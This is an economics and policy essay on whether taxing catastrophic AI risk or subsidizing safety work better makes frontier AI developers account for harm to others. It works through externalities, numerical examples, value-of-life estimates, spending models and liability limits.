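# Taxing AI risk or subsidizing AI safety: two ways to make developers account for catastrophic harm

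## What cost do AI developers leave to others, and how could a tax or a subsidy change that?

A Pigouvian tax is a charge on a harmful activity, set equal to the harm that one more unit of the activity does to outsiders. A safety subsidy is a public grant or tax credit that lowers what a company pays for safety work. Economists and lawyers have proposed each of them for frontier developers (also called labs), the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Both proposals respond to catastrophic risk, the chance of very large, possibly irreversible harm, such as mass death or loss of human control over AI. A developer decides how fast to move and how carefully to check its work, but most of the people who would suffer from a bad decision have no part in making it.

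### Harm that the developer does not pay for

An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people other than the decision-maker. Factory smoke is the textbook case. The factory's owner pays for coal, wages and machines, and so has a reason to economize on them, but the neighbours pay for the damage from the smoke. The British economist Arthur Pigou, in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), counted injury to buildings and vegetables, the expense of washing clothes and cleaning rooms, and extra spending on artificial light. Because the owner doesn't pay these costs, the factory makes more smoke than it would if the owner did.

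Pigou argued that the state could close the gap between what an activity earns its owner and what it is worth to everyone, most obviously through "bounties and taxes". *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling 2010), an introduction for the International Monetary Fund, gives the rule for setting them, which is to tax polluters by the cost of the harm to others and subsidize people who benefit outsiders by the amount the outsiders gain. Pigou used smoke as an example on the subsidy side, because a factory owner who spends money on preventing it benefits the town but can't charge for that benefit. Smoke can therefore be used to argue for either a tax on emitting it or a subsidy for preventing it.

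A developer choosing between releasing a new model in March and releasing it in June has the factory owner's problem on a larger scale. Three months' head start brings in revenue and customers, and nearly all of that gain stays with the firm. Suppose the March date means less testing, and that the missing tests add one chance in a million of a catastrophe that kills everyone. With eight billion people alive, that comes to 8,000 expected deaths. If the firm's owners and staff number 8,000, their part of the total is 0.008 of a death. A firm that looked only at the danger to its own people would be counting one millionth of the harm. (The one in a million is an invention for the sake of the arithmetic; many experts, according to Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, put the danger over the next decade at no less than the Covid-19 mortality risk of roughly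 0.3 percent.)

Real developers have more at stake than that, because a catastrophe would also wipe out the firm's future profits. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models this loss. In the model, a disaster at any lab destroys the prospects of every lab, so each has a selfish reason to be careful. But each lab still undercounts the harm. With three equal labs, each bears a third of the loss that its own extra speed makes more likely, and its two rivals bear the rest. Gan calls this the hazard externality. Even a third overstates a lab's share of the total harm, because the model includes only the labs' losses and not the rest of humanity's. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) adds future generations to those who carry the risk without sharing the profit.

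AI labs spend tens to hundreds of times as much on capability as on safety, according to Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's *Racing to Safety* (2026). This ratio alone is weak evidence that labs neglect safety, because nobody knows what the right ratio for AI would be, and a carmaker presumably also spends far more on the rest of the car than on the brakes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) provides more telling evidence when it states that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. If those methods were available and developers did not use them, ignorance cannot be the whole explanation, and weak incentives become a more likely one.

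Markets can sometimes correct an externality without the state. Ronald Coase argued in 1960, as Helbling recounts, that a polluter and the people downwind can bargain. The neighbours offer money for cleaner air, and the factory accepts if the offer exceeds the profit it would give up. For this to work, property rights must be clear, negotiation must take little time and money, and neither side can know much more than the other. None of these conditions looks likely to hold for AI risk. Eight billion people cannot negotiate with an AI lab, and the lab knows far more about its model than they do.

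Customers give AI developers some reason to invest in safety. In the model of *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), businesses that build products on an AI system bear costs when it proves unsafe, so they will pay more for access to a safer one, and the provider invests in safety to earn the higher fee. That seems right for ordinary failures, but the model does not cover catastrophic risk, and it is hard to see how the same mechanism could. A bank will pay extra for a chatbot that doesn't mislead its clients, but it has much less reason to pay for a slightly lower chance of an engineered pandemic. The bank would be one victim among billions, and its competitors would get the same protection without paying.

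### Safety knowledge that others use for free

Even a developer that paid in full for the risk it creates would probably do too little safety research, because the research also benefits people who never pay for it. For example, *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) recounts that Volvo in effect opened its three-point seat belt to rival carmakers in 1959. The design then protected people in other companies' cars, and Volvo had no way to charge for that benefit. Ford had tried selling safety directly in 1956, offering seat belts for a $9 surcharge, but it gained no competitive edge.

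A lab that discovers a better way to catch an AI system deceiving its users collects only a fraction of the discovery's value. Once the method is public, rivals can apply it to their own models at little cost, which makes the public safer whichever lab's product it uses. Pigou thought scientific research was the most important case of a service that goes unpaid, and later economists have mostly agreed. One reasonable counterargument is that companies can do too much research when each is mainly trying to take profits from the others. *A Tale of Two Market Failures* (Jaffe, Newell and Stavins, 2004) considers this argument but concludes that the evidence is against it, since society earns considerably more from research than the firms that fund it do.

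Firms have too little reason to use clean technology, since they pay little for the harm their pollution does, and too little reason to invent it, since others will copy it without paying. Markets therefore provide too little of it. AI safety research plausibly has the same two problems. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) draws this comparison on the grounds that safety research consists mostly of ideas and algorithms, which spread to other firms more readily than machines or buildings do, and that much of its cost comes up front. This is an inference from research in other fields, and it does not show how much AI safety research spreads to other firms.

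A lab that shares can also lose more than the fee it forgoes. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a lab that has found evidence of a dangerous capability and could warn the people who must defend against it. The warning helps the defenders, but it is also a sign to a competitor that the lab has made progress, and the competitor may start its next round of research sooner. In one equilibrium of the model, a larger reporting subsidy produces more warnings but also makes each one more likely to speed up the competitor's research.

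A tax addresses the harm a developer imposes on others without paying for it, while a subsidy addresses the knowledge it supplies without being able to charge for it. A tax on risk gives a lab a reason to make its own model safer, but no reason to share its methods with competitors. The knowledge argument for a subsidy is stronger for some safety work than for other work, depending on how much other firms can use. They can easily adopt a new technique for inspecting models, but reading the logs of one company's model mostly helps with that model, so the case for subsidizing it has to rest on the harm it prevents.

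### What a developer buys when it buys safety

A safety input is something a developer buys to reduce risk, though buying it may not have that effect. The inputs considered here are human review, AI-assisted review, testing before release, and compute (chips and the electricity to run them) for safety research.

Human review means people read what an AI system produces, such as computer code or a record of its actions, and approve or reject it. The developer pays the reviewers' wages and has to wait for their decisions. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that supervision does not scale easily when an AI agent works faster than a person can check, or outside the reviewer's expertise. Hiring more reviewers helps with speed but does not supply the missing expertise. According to *READY or Not* (2026), rules that require a human reviewer can make matters worse by giving false assurance when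 the reviewer is unable to do the checking.

AI-assisted review is meant to get around this. Much of it is called scalable oversight, which covers methods for people, often helped by AI, to check AI work that they could not reliably judge unaided. One approach breaks a hard judgment into easier ones. People may not be able to tell at a glance whether a long piece of AI-written research is sound, but a person may be able to check a single step, and the results of many such checks then inform a judgment of the whole. In another approach, debate, AI systems argue for and against a claim, and a human judge decides which argument is sound.

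These methods are still largely at the research stage. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) finds it unclear whether they work on open-ended research tasks, where there is often no quick way to tell a good answer from one that only seems good. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a frontier lab using such protocols in production. For now, public money for scalable oversight would mostly fund attempts to invent it. That fits the argument from shared knowledge fairly well, but it makes the return on any particular grant hard to predict.

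Testing before release includes capability measurements, outside audits, and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Delaying a release may cost a developer more than the testers' salaries. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that a developer that holds a model back for more tests risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. A tax credit for testing staff would not win back those customers. The report also finds only limited evidence on how well current risk management practices work in the real world.

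Serving customers, building stronger models and doing safety research all use the same scarce chips, so giving more computing time to safety leaves less for the other two. In Gan's illustrative scenario, labs at full speed put half their compute into capability research and 5 percent into safety. The scenario also assumes diminishing returns, so quadrupling safety's share of compute makes safety knowledge grow only one and a half times as fast. These assumed numbers could be well off, but they show why a regulator can't measure safety just by counting chips.

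AI researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the extra cost, delay or lost performance of a safer AI system compared with a less safe one. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) uses it for the way safety testing slows a developer down. The name can be confusing in a discussion of actual taxes, because no government collects the alignment tax. A developer bears it through later releases and chips occupied by safety work, and can avoid it by being less careful. A safety subsidy would cover part of the alignment tax, while a Pigouvian tax would leave it unchanged and make avoiding it more expensive.

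### Charging before or after the harm

A government that wants developers to pay for risk must also decide when to charge them. An ex ante charge is based on expected harm and set before any harm occurs. An ex post charge is a payment for harm that has occurred, through a tax or a court award. In theory, the two can give the same incentive. A developer that faces a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $1 billion court award has an expected loss of $1 million. A $1 million levy at release would affect its decision about as much, provided the developer cares only about average losses and could pay the full $1 billion.

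If developers pay only after a disaster happens, nobody has to estimate its probability beforehand, but somebody has to prove who caused it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes harms that are hard to trace to particular design choices, with responsibility spread across model developers, the companies that build applications, and users. After the very worst disasters, there may also be no court left to award damages.

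Tan accepts that last point but argues that liability would still deter developers, because a failure that could cause extinction could also cause a smaller disaster that leaves the courts working, and a developer cannot know beforehand which it will be. This is a fair reply, but it works only to the extent that the developer expects survivable disasters to be expensive, and liability still charges nothing for the unsurvivable ones. An ex ante charge avoids that problem because it is collected before any disaster, but it requires someone to quantify the risk.

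Legislators and scholars have already proposed taxes and credits for AI, and the choice between them depends on four practical questions. The first is what can be measured. A utility meters the electricity a data centre uses, but Faivre and Cen call estimates of the probability and expected harm of an AI catastrophe inherently speculative. A subsidy needs no such estimate, but it does need a way to tell safety work from other work. The second question is who captures the money, because a grant meant to buy more safety could instead raise the lab's profits or the pay of the few people qualified to do the work. The third is whether a subsidy funds work the developer would have done anyway. A developer that already planned to run a test can let the public pay for it and spend the savings on developing AI faster. The fourth is who ultimately pays, since a lab may be able to pass a tax on to its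 customers, and taxpayers fund a subsidy.

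## Do a tax on risk and a subsidy for safety have the same effect?

A tax on risk and a subsidy for safety can give a developer equally strong reasons to be careful. But the tax makes AI activity less profitable while the subsidy makes it more profitable, so they have different effects on how much of it takes place.

*Environmental Economics* (Cropper and Oates, 1992) illustrates the similarity with sulfur. Suppose a government either taxes a power plant 10 cents for each pound of sulfur it emits or pays it 10 cents for each pound it cuts. Emitting one more pound leaves the plant 10 cents worse off in both cases, because it either owes the tax or misses the payment. The plant therefore gains by removing any sulfur that costs less than 10 cents a pound to remove. Similarly, a lab that would lose $1 million by skipping a test has the same reason to run it whether the million is a tax or a forgone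 bonus.

The lab's owners would much prefer the bonus. Baumol and Oates (1988), in *Taxes versus subsidies*, compare polluters who ask for public help to a robber who wants his victims to pay for him to give up crime. They admit that some cases are more sympathetic, such as a firm that built its smoky factory far from town and was surrounded by houses decades later. But because polluters prefer to be paid, subsidies are also easier to pass. The 2022 US climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act, put no price on carbon and offered subsidies originally estimated at about $370 billion, according to Driesen and Popp (2025) in *The Law and Economics of Subsidies*.

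### Subsidies that attract new firms

Profits also affect how many firms there are. In *When subsidies for pollution abatement increase total emissions*, Kohn (1992) credits Baumol and Oates with first recognizing that a subsidy can lower pollution at each firm but raise it across the industry.

In an invented example, ten factories each make 10 units of a good, sell them at $10 apiece and break even. Each unit produced gives off one unit of smoke, and a factory can reduce its smoke only by making less of the good. (Each factory's costs are $50 plus half the square of its output, and buyers want 300 units minus 20 for every dollar of the price.) The government can either tax smoke at $1.80 a unit or pay each factory $1.80 for every unit by which its smoke falls below 10.

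Under either policy, each factory at first cuts its output to 8.8 units, the price rises to $10.60, and total smoke falls from 100 to 88. But each factory loses $11.28 under the tax and makes a profit of $6.72 under the subsidy. Under the tax, factories close until the remaining ones break even, and smoke falls to 64. Under the subsidy, new factories open and claim the same payment until the profits are gone. The industry ends up with 13 factories making 8 units each, and total smoke rises to 104, more than the original 100.

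The price also falls below its starting level, to $9.80. Kohn explains that it has to fall because, if it stayed above its old level, a factory could refuse the subsidy, go back to its old output and make a profit, so more factories would keep opening. At the lower price people buy more of the good, and making more of it produces the extra smoke.

This outcome isn't inevitable. Kohn describes simulations by the economist Stuart Mestelman in which total emissions fall, either because firms pollute less per unit as they shrink or because new firms bid up the pay of scarce managers. The second reason seems to fit AI, where a new lab would have to compete for chips and experienced researchers. Training a frontier model is also so expensive that a modest safety subsidy probably wouldn't bring in many new labs. But if every additional model qualified for its own payment, existing labs would have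 a reason to build more models.

Cropper and Oates explain that to get the right number of firms, each firm must bear the total cost of its pollution, not only the cost of the last unit. A subsidy can be designed to meet this condition. In a scheme by Gene Mumy that they describe, only existing firms get a baseline above zero, and an owner can sell the right to payment or keep collecting it after closing the business. The payments therefore give nobody a reason to open a factory or keep one open. Pezzey (2003), in *Emission Taxes and Tradeable Permits*, traces disagreements about long-run efficiency to whether such an allowance goes only to firms that produce or is a full property right. For AI, the property-right version would mean paying today's labs for risk they no longer create, even if they have shut down. This could work in theory, but a legislature seems unlikely to vote for it.

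### Paying for lower risk or paying for effort

The factory subsidy rewards a result, which is less smoke. An equivalent AI subsidy would pay a lab for each unit that it cut its systems' total risk below a baseline. Grants and tax credits for safety work would usually pay for a safety input instead, such as reviewers' hours.

Safety inputs, such as hours of review, may not reduce risk, and subsidizing them gives a lab no reason to do less AI work. A factory paid to cut smoke can earn money by producing less, but a lab paid for each hour of review earns more when it has more AI work to review. So a subsidy for inputs doesn't have the same effect as the tax even in the short run, before new firms enter.

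Governments still have a good reason to pay for inputs. Fullerton and Mohr (2002) point out in *Suggested Subsidies are Sub-optimal Unless Combined with an Output Tax* that a purchase leaves an invoice the other party can confirm, while secretly dumped waste does not. Similarly, a lab can show an auditor what it paid for testing, but it has no such record of a one-in-a-million chance of disaster.

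Fullerton and Mohr distinguish between a policy's substitution effect and its output effect. A tax on harm makes the harmful way of producing something more expensive than the cleaner way, so firms do less harm per unit (the substitution effect). It also raises the product's price, so people buy fewer units (the output effect). A subsidy for the cleaner input has a similar substitution effect, but it makes the product cheaper, so people buy more units.

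In one model of toxic waste, the government pays about 35 percent of the cost of legal disposal, and illegal dumping falls by 42 percent. Because getting rid of waste is now cheaper, firms also produce 45 percent more of it in total. The net benefit to society is still 11 percent higher than with no policy, since a dumped barrel does far more damage than a legally handled one. A subsidy that increases activity can therefore still be worthwhile, depending on how much harm the extra activity does and how much the subsidy prevents.

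### A worked example

We can make the same comparison for AI with invented numbers. Let A be the amount of work that AI agents do, and suppose buyers will pay 20 − A for the last unit. Each unit costs 8 to produce. The developer can also buy an amount of oversight, s, for each unit at a cost of s²/2, so each further bit of oversight costs more than the one before. The expected harm to outsiders is 12 − 3s per unit. Competition keeps the price equal to the developer's cost per unit.

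**With no policy,** oversight costs the developer money and earns it nothing, so s = 0. The price is 8, and buyers take 12 units. Each unit causes harm of 12, for a total of 144. Buyers gain 72, the difference between what they were willing to pay and what they paid (half of 12 × 12). The net value to society is 72 − 144 = −72, so it would be better to have no AI work at all.

**A tax equal to the harm** makes the developer pay 12 − 3s on each unit of work. One more unit of oversight saves 3 in tax at a marginal cost of s, so the developer stops at s = 3. Oversight then costs 4.5 per unit of work and the tax is 3, which brings the price to 15.5. Buyers take 4.5 units, so total harm is 3 × 4.5 = 13.5. The tax raises the same amount, which offsets the harm, so society's net gain is the buyers' gain of about 10.1.

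With a **subsidy of 3 for each unit of oversight**, another unit earns the developer 3 instead of saving it 3, so it again chooses s = 3. But it receives 9 for oversight that costs 4.5, and competition passes the difference on to buyers, lowering the price to 3.5. Buyers take 16.5 units and gain about 136.1, but the government spends 148.5 and total harm is 3 × 16.5 = 49.5. Net social value is 136.1 − 148.5 − 49.5, or about −61.9.

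**Suppose the government pays only existing developers, for each unit of total harm below 144.** Every unit of work now costs the developer 3 in lost payment, just as it cost 3 in tax. Oversight, price, activity and harm are therefore the same as under the tax. The government pays out 130.5 instead of collecting 13.5, so the developers are 144 better off than under the tax.

| Policy | Oversight per unit | Price | Activity | Total harm | Public money | Net social value |
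|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8 | 12 | 144 | 0 | −72 |
| Tax equal to harm | 3 | 15.5 | 4.5 | 13.5 | +13.5 | about 10.1 |
| Subsidy for oversight | 3 | 3.5 | 16.5 | 49.5 | −148.5 | about −61.9 |
| Payment for lower total harm | 3 | 15.5 | 4.5 | 13.5 | −130.5 | about 10.1 |

The oversight subsidy reduces harm by about two-thirds, which would satisfy someone who cared only about preventing harm. But it does badly on net value because it pays for AI work that people hardly want. The last unit sold is worth 3.5 to its buyer but costs society 15.5, including production, oversight and the remaining harm. Even the best subsidy rate, about 1.75, leaves net value at about −41, because no payment for oversight can make the developer charge for the harm that remains.

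The example assumes that a dollar of public money is worth the same wherever it comes from. In practice, it would also matter that a tax raises public money while a subsidy spends it. Faivre and Cen count steady funding for AI oversight as one of three reasons to tax the industry, and a subsidy would compete for that money.

### When a safety subsidy makes total harm worse

With other numbers, the subsidy increases harm. Suppose buyers will pay only 12 − A for the last unit, and harm per unit is 12 − s, so that oversight is a third as effective as before. Production still costs 8. With no policy, buyers take 4 units, and total harm is 48. A subsidy of 1 for each unit of oversight leads the developer to choose s = 1. For each unit it sells, it receives 1 and spends 0.5 on oversight, so the price falls to 7.5 and buyers take 4.5 units. Harm per unit falls to 11, but total harm rises to 49.5.

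Fullerton and Mohr's general condition is that total harm rises when activity grows by a larger percentage than harm per unit falls. Here activity grows by 12.5 percent and harm per unit falls by about 8 percent.

This result assumes both that buyers will pay little more than the service costs to produce and that oversight has a weak effect. When few people think the service is worth its price, a small price cut increases use by a large proportion. Neither assumption is enough by itself, because the same subsidy lowers harm from 144 to 137.5 with the original demand and from 48 to 40.5 with the original effectiveness.

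The effect on harm also depends on the size of the subsidy. At a rate of 0.5, harm in the second example would fall slightly, to about 47.4, and it would rise above 48 only when the rate passed about 0.7. Each equal increase in the rate adds the same amount of oversight, but the surplus that goes into lower prices grows with the square of the rate.

In *The Macroeconomics of Clean Energy Subsidies*, Casey, Jeon and Traeger find that subsidies for producing clean energy increase carbon emissions under some commonly used assumptions. The outcome depends on how easily clean energy replaces dirty energy and how much more energy people use when it gets cheaper. If clean energy replaces dirty energy more easily, the tax credits in the Inflation Reduction Act reduce emissions modestly, but a tax on dirty energy still reduces them considerably more. The equivalent question for AI is whether customers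 offered a cheaper, safer system would give up a riskier one or use both.

For frontier AI today, a safety subsidy seems unlikely to increase total risk by lowering prices, because safety is such a small part of what labs spend. Fullerton and Mohr note that the output effect is negligible where pollution control costs little relative to other costs, and Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's spending ratio suggests that this is true of safety at AI labs. Suppose safety makes up 1 percent of a lab's costs and the government pays for all of it. If the lab passed on the whole saving, and buyers bought 2 percent more for each 1 percent off the price, activity would grow by about 2 percent. Total risk would still fall if the safety work cut the risk per unit by more than that. The worked examples exaggerate the output effect, since in the first one the subsidy is larger than the whole cost of production. They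 would be more realistic for a service in which people reviewed every action an AI agent took, because review could then be most of the cost.

The examples also assume many competing sellers. A firm with little competition charges high prices, so it already sells less than would be best for society, and a tax makes it sell even less. Cropper and Oates describe James Buchanan's argument that such a tax could do more harm than good. They also report an estimate by Oates and Diana Strassmann that the losses from reduced output are usually small compared with the gains from reduced pollution. That estimate is about pollution, and the gains from reducing a catastrophic harm could be much larger.

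High profits can also be a problem with a subsidy. In the model of *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, subsidies increase both the provider's safety investment and the industry's profits. If the profits pay for faster growth, activity can rise even when prices don't fall. Developers may also accept more danger to be first, as *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) describes, but the examples don't include such racing.

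### Why two problems call for two instruments

Under the oversight subsidy in the first example, the developer buys the right amount of oversight for each unit of work but sells far too many units. Changing the subsidy rate can't correct both problems at once, because a rate high enough to produce the right amount of oversight per unit makes the overselling worse.

Adding a charge on AI work to the subsidy can reproduce the effect of the tax on harm. If the government keeps the subsidy of 3 and also charges 12 on every unit of AI work, a developer that buys s units of oversight pays 12 − 3s per unit of work. This is the same amount it would pay under the tax on harm, so it chooses s = 3 and sells 4.5 units. The government has to measure oversight and sales at each developer, but not harm. It still needs to know how dangerous the work is without oversight and how much oversight reduces the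 danger. Fullerton and Mohr show that such a pair can fully replace the missing tax in their models of deforestation and toxic waste. In the toxic-waste model, the best combination brings more than three times the gain of the subsidy alone and ends illegal dumping.

In that case both instruments address a single problem, the harm to outsiders. Labs also can't charge for some of the knowledge their research produces, which is a separate problem. *R&D Subsidies and Climate Policy* (Popp 2006) cites typical returns on research of 7 to 15 percent for the firm that pays for it and 30 to 50 percent for society. A tax equal to the harm doesn't address this gap. The government could raise the tax above the harm to encourage more research, but then developers would also give up AI work whose benefits exceed its harm.

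Popp uses a model of the world economy and climate to test a carbon tax and research subsidies separately. The subsidies raise spending on carbon-free energy research by about 50 percent by 2105 but barely change emissions, because they help people invent cleaner technology without giving anyone a reason to use it. The tax lowers emissions by about 15 percent by 2105 but increases that research by only about 5 percent. The tax alone achieves 95 percent of the economic gain of using both, and the subsidies alone achieve about 10 percent.

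These percentages shouldn't be applied to AI. Popp's model includes a working but expensive carbon-free technology from the start, so a tax can push people towards it. If nobody knows how to oversee very capable AI systems, a tax can make labs build fewer of them or wait, but it can't make them use a method that doesn't exist. Research would then be worth much more than it is in Popp's model. Jaffe and colleagues similarly find it hard to see how markets would supply the technology needed in the extreme case of catastrophic climate change, even if environmental policy sent firms the right signals about expected costs.

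A subsidy could also work on its own if research made safe systems as cheap and capable as unsafe ones. The alignment tax would then be close to zero, and labs would have little reason to refuse the safer method. But as long as the safer method is more expensive or slower, a subsidy for inventing it doesn't compensate a lab for using it. A lab could accept a grant, publish an excellent technique for catching deceptive models, and release its own next model without it.

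## How large would the tax have to be, and could a developer pay it?

A Pigouvian tax on releasing an AI model would equal the chance of catastrophe that the release adds, multiplied by the harm the catastrophe would do. When the harm is mostly deaths, setting the tax requires putting a dollar value on those deaths.

US agencies already put a dollar value on preventing deaths when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. They use the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to save one life on average. Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that researchers get these amounts by asking people or by observing their behavior, such as how much extra pay workers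 get for dangerous jobs. The Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

### The bill for one model

At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. A developer whose model adds a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing everyone would therefore owe $340 billion, or $3.4 billion if the added chance were one in a million.

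A leading developer could pay the smaller bill of $3.4 billion. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had revenue of nearly $4.6 billion in 2025 and then $11.5 billion in a single quarter, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026). The smaller bill is about 30 percent of that quarter's revenue, while the $340 billion bill is more than seven years of revenue at the same pace.

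Experts' risk estimates differ by more than enough to move a model from one tax bill to the other. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question. That estimate covers AI as a whole, but setting the tax requires one for each model. Suppose developers release 500 frontier models and each carries an equal share of the risk. A total risk of 5 percent would then imply a tax of $340 billion per model, while 0.05 percent would imply $3.4 billion. By comparison, moving from the lowest to the highest value of a life in the Department of Transportation's range raises the tax by a factor of less than three.

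The tax also depends on whose lives the government counts. Valuing all eight billion people at the American figure gives $80,000 trillion, so the tax on a one-in-a-million risk would be $80 billion instead of $3.4 billion. That difference can change whether a lab is allowed to go ahead. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil imagines a lab with a 50 percent chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. Weil calls this a bad bet for the world, and the expected harm of $80 billion does exceed the expected profit of $50 billion. But a government that counted only American deaths would put the expected harm at $3.4 billion and let the lab go ahead.

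### Jones's estimate of what to spend

Jones, an economist at Stanford, uses the same $10 million to ask how much society should spend on reducing AI's existential risk. Avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth 1 percent of $10 million, or $100,000, to each person. That is more than annual US output per person, about $85,000. But the money would protect the rest of a person's life, and people could spread the payments over the 10 or 20 years before the danger arrives. By this rough calculation, spending 5 to 10 percent of income a year could make sense.

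The rough calculation leaves out how well the spending works, so Jones builds a model that includes it. In it, a typical person divides income between consumption and reducing risk, and there is a 1 percent chance that everyone dies at the end of ten years. Spending can lower that risk to no less than 0.5 percent, and spending a total of one year's GDP would lower it to 0.75 percent. Each additional dollar removes less risk than the one before and is harder to give up, because less is left to live on. The best choice is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent.

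Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Assumption | Best spending, percent of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 |
| Risk is 0.5 percent | 8.3 |
| Risk is 2 percent | 23.2 |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A year's GDP removes four-fifths of the removable risk | 12.5 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 |
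| People also value future generations, counted as one more population the size of today's | 29.5 |

More effective spending can lower the best amount, as in the sixth row, because less money then does most of the job.

None of these changes brings the best amount of spending near zero, but larger ones do. In the baseline, the first dollar of spending brings roughly three dollars of benefit. If spending were one-fifth as effective, or if the risk were 0.1 percent, the first dollar would bring less than a dollar of benefit, and the best amount would be zero. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn assumptions. The best amount averaged 8.1 percent of GDP across the runs. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of them and zero in a third.

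According to Gilson (2026), Jones said in January 2026 that the right amount was at least 1 percent of US GDP, or over $310 billion a year. That seems a reasonable reading of the simulations, though they don't establish it as a minimum. Jones chose the ranges they use, including a risk anywhere from 0 to 2 percent, and nobody has measured how much existential risk spending a year's GDP would remove. I put much more weight on the general point that a 1 percent risk to everyone's life justifies a lot of spending, if the spending works, than on any of the percentages.

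A government needs only the risk and the value of a life to set a tax. To set a subsidy budget by Jones's method, it would also need the most doubtful of these numbers, which are how much of the risk money can remove and how quickly. Under a tax, developers have to find those out, and they are better placed than the government to do so.

### Leaving out future generations

Jones's baseline counts only people who are alive today, and Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should justify their catastrophe policy the same way. Some longtermists think extinction would be terrible mainly because so many future people would never exist. Shulman and Thornley object that a policy built on this premise would demand extreme sacrifices from people today for tiny reductions in risk, and that voters would reject it. Counting a thousand future people for every living American would raise the tax on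 a one-in-a-million risk from $3.4 billion to about $3.4 trillion.

They also think governments don't need the premise. Their example is a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that costs less than $400 billion over a decade. They assume it lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points. Each American's risk of death then falls by at least 0.055 percentage points, which saves 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the low end of the official range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Because the benefit comes later than the cost, they discount it by 7 percent a year for ten years, which leaves $646 billion. About 80 percent of that benefit goes to Americans alive today, and their share alone exceeds the cost of the package.

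These assumptions are deliberately cautious. Under the ones Shulman and Thornley find more reasonable, the benefits are over 20 times the cost. But the 0.1-point reduction is their own judgment, and most of the package goes to preventing pandemics, with at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance. The example is good evidence that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can justify large sums without counting future generations, but it provides little evidence of what a billion dollars of AI safety work would achieve.

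### Why charging afterwards fails

An ex post charge gives a developer the same incentive as a tax only if the developer could pay it in full. A firm worth $1 trillion that handed over everything it owned would cover about 0.03 percent of a $3,400 trillion loss. That size is realistic for an AI developer. ABC News' *Anthropic seeks valuation of about $1.3 trillion* (2026) reports that the company was seeking that valuation in November 2026.

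If the trillion-dollar firm released a model with a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing everyone, its expected payment would be at most $100 million, compared with a tax of $340 billion. Even the $100 million estimate is too high, because no court or survivor would be left to collect the money, and the owners would already have lost the firm.

The same problem arises in much smaller disasters. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analyses people and firms that are "judgment proof", meaning that they can't pay all they might owe. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that creates a $100,000 liability the same as one that creates a $30,000 liability. So an electric company with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that it wouldn't build if it had to pay for billions in damage, and may then spend too little on running it safely.

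Suppose an AI firm worth $100 billion has a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. A $200 million test would halve that chance. The test saves the public $500 million in expected harm, so the firm ought to run it. But the firm can't lose more than $100 billion, so the test saves the firm only $50 million in expected payments, and the firm does better by skipping it.

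Shavell finds that the problem is smaller under a negligence rule, which makes a firm pay only if it was careless. A firm that takes proper care avoids all liability, which may make care worthwhile even if the firm couldn't have paid the full damages. But this works only if a court knows what proper care is. Weil points out in *Your AI Breaks It?* that AI safety is an unsolved technical problem, so a lab could follow every established practice and still release something very dangerous.

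Insurance could increase what a firm is able to pay, but a judgment-proof firm has little reason to buy it. In Shavell's example, 70% of the premium for $100,000 of cover would pay for losses that the buyer would never have borne. A government could make insurance compulsory, but insurers' capacity is limited. Weil told AXRP that policies tend to max out at around $10 billion, while *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* puts the limit for one company at no more than $20 billion, which would cover 2,000 deaths at $10 million each.

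That article, whose author works for an AI insurance company, concludes that inability to pay is not the main thing distorting developers' decisions, because the largest technology companies could absorb a $20 billion loss. The argument is convincing for a disaster of that size, which the article uses because insurers could cover it, but it doesn't apply to a disaster that kills a million people and costs 500 times as much.

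Governments sometimes take on the losses that insurers can't. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes the US scheme for nuclear power, in which insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of an accident, the nuclear industry together covers about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest. The paper suggests something similar for AI. If the government covered the top layer for free, it would be subsidizing the most dangerous part of the business. It could instead charge a premium based on the risk, but *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* notes that for existential risks such a premium is effectively a Pigouvian tax. To set the premium, the government would still have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

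### Damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes making developers pay for catastrophes that nearly happened. They would pay punitive damages, which go beyond the victims' own losses, to stand in for harm that no court could make a developer pay for. Weil would combine these with strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Courts already apply strict liability to people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers.

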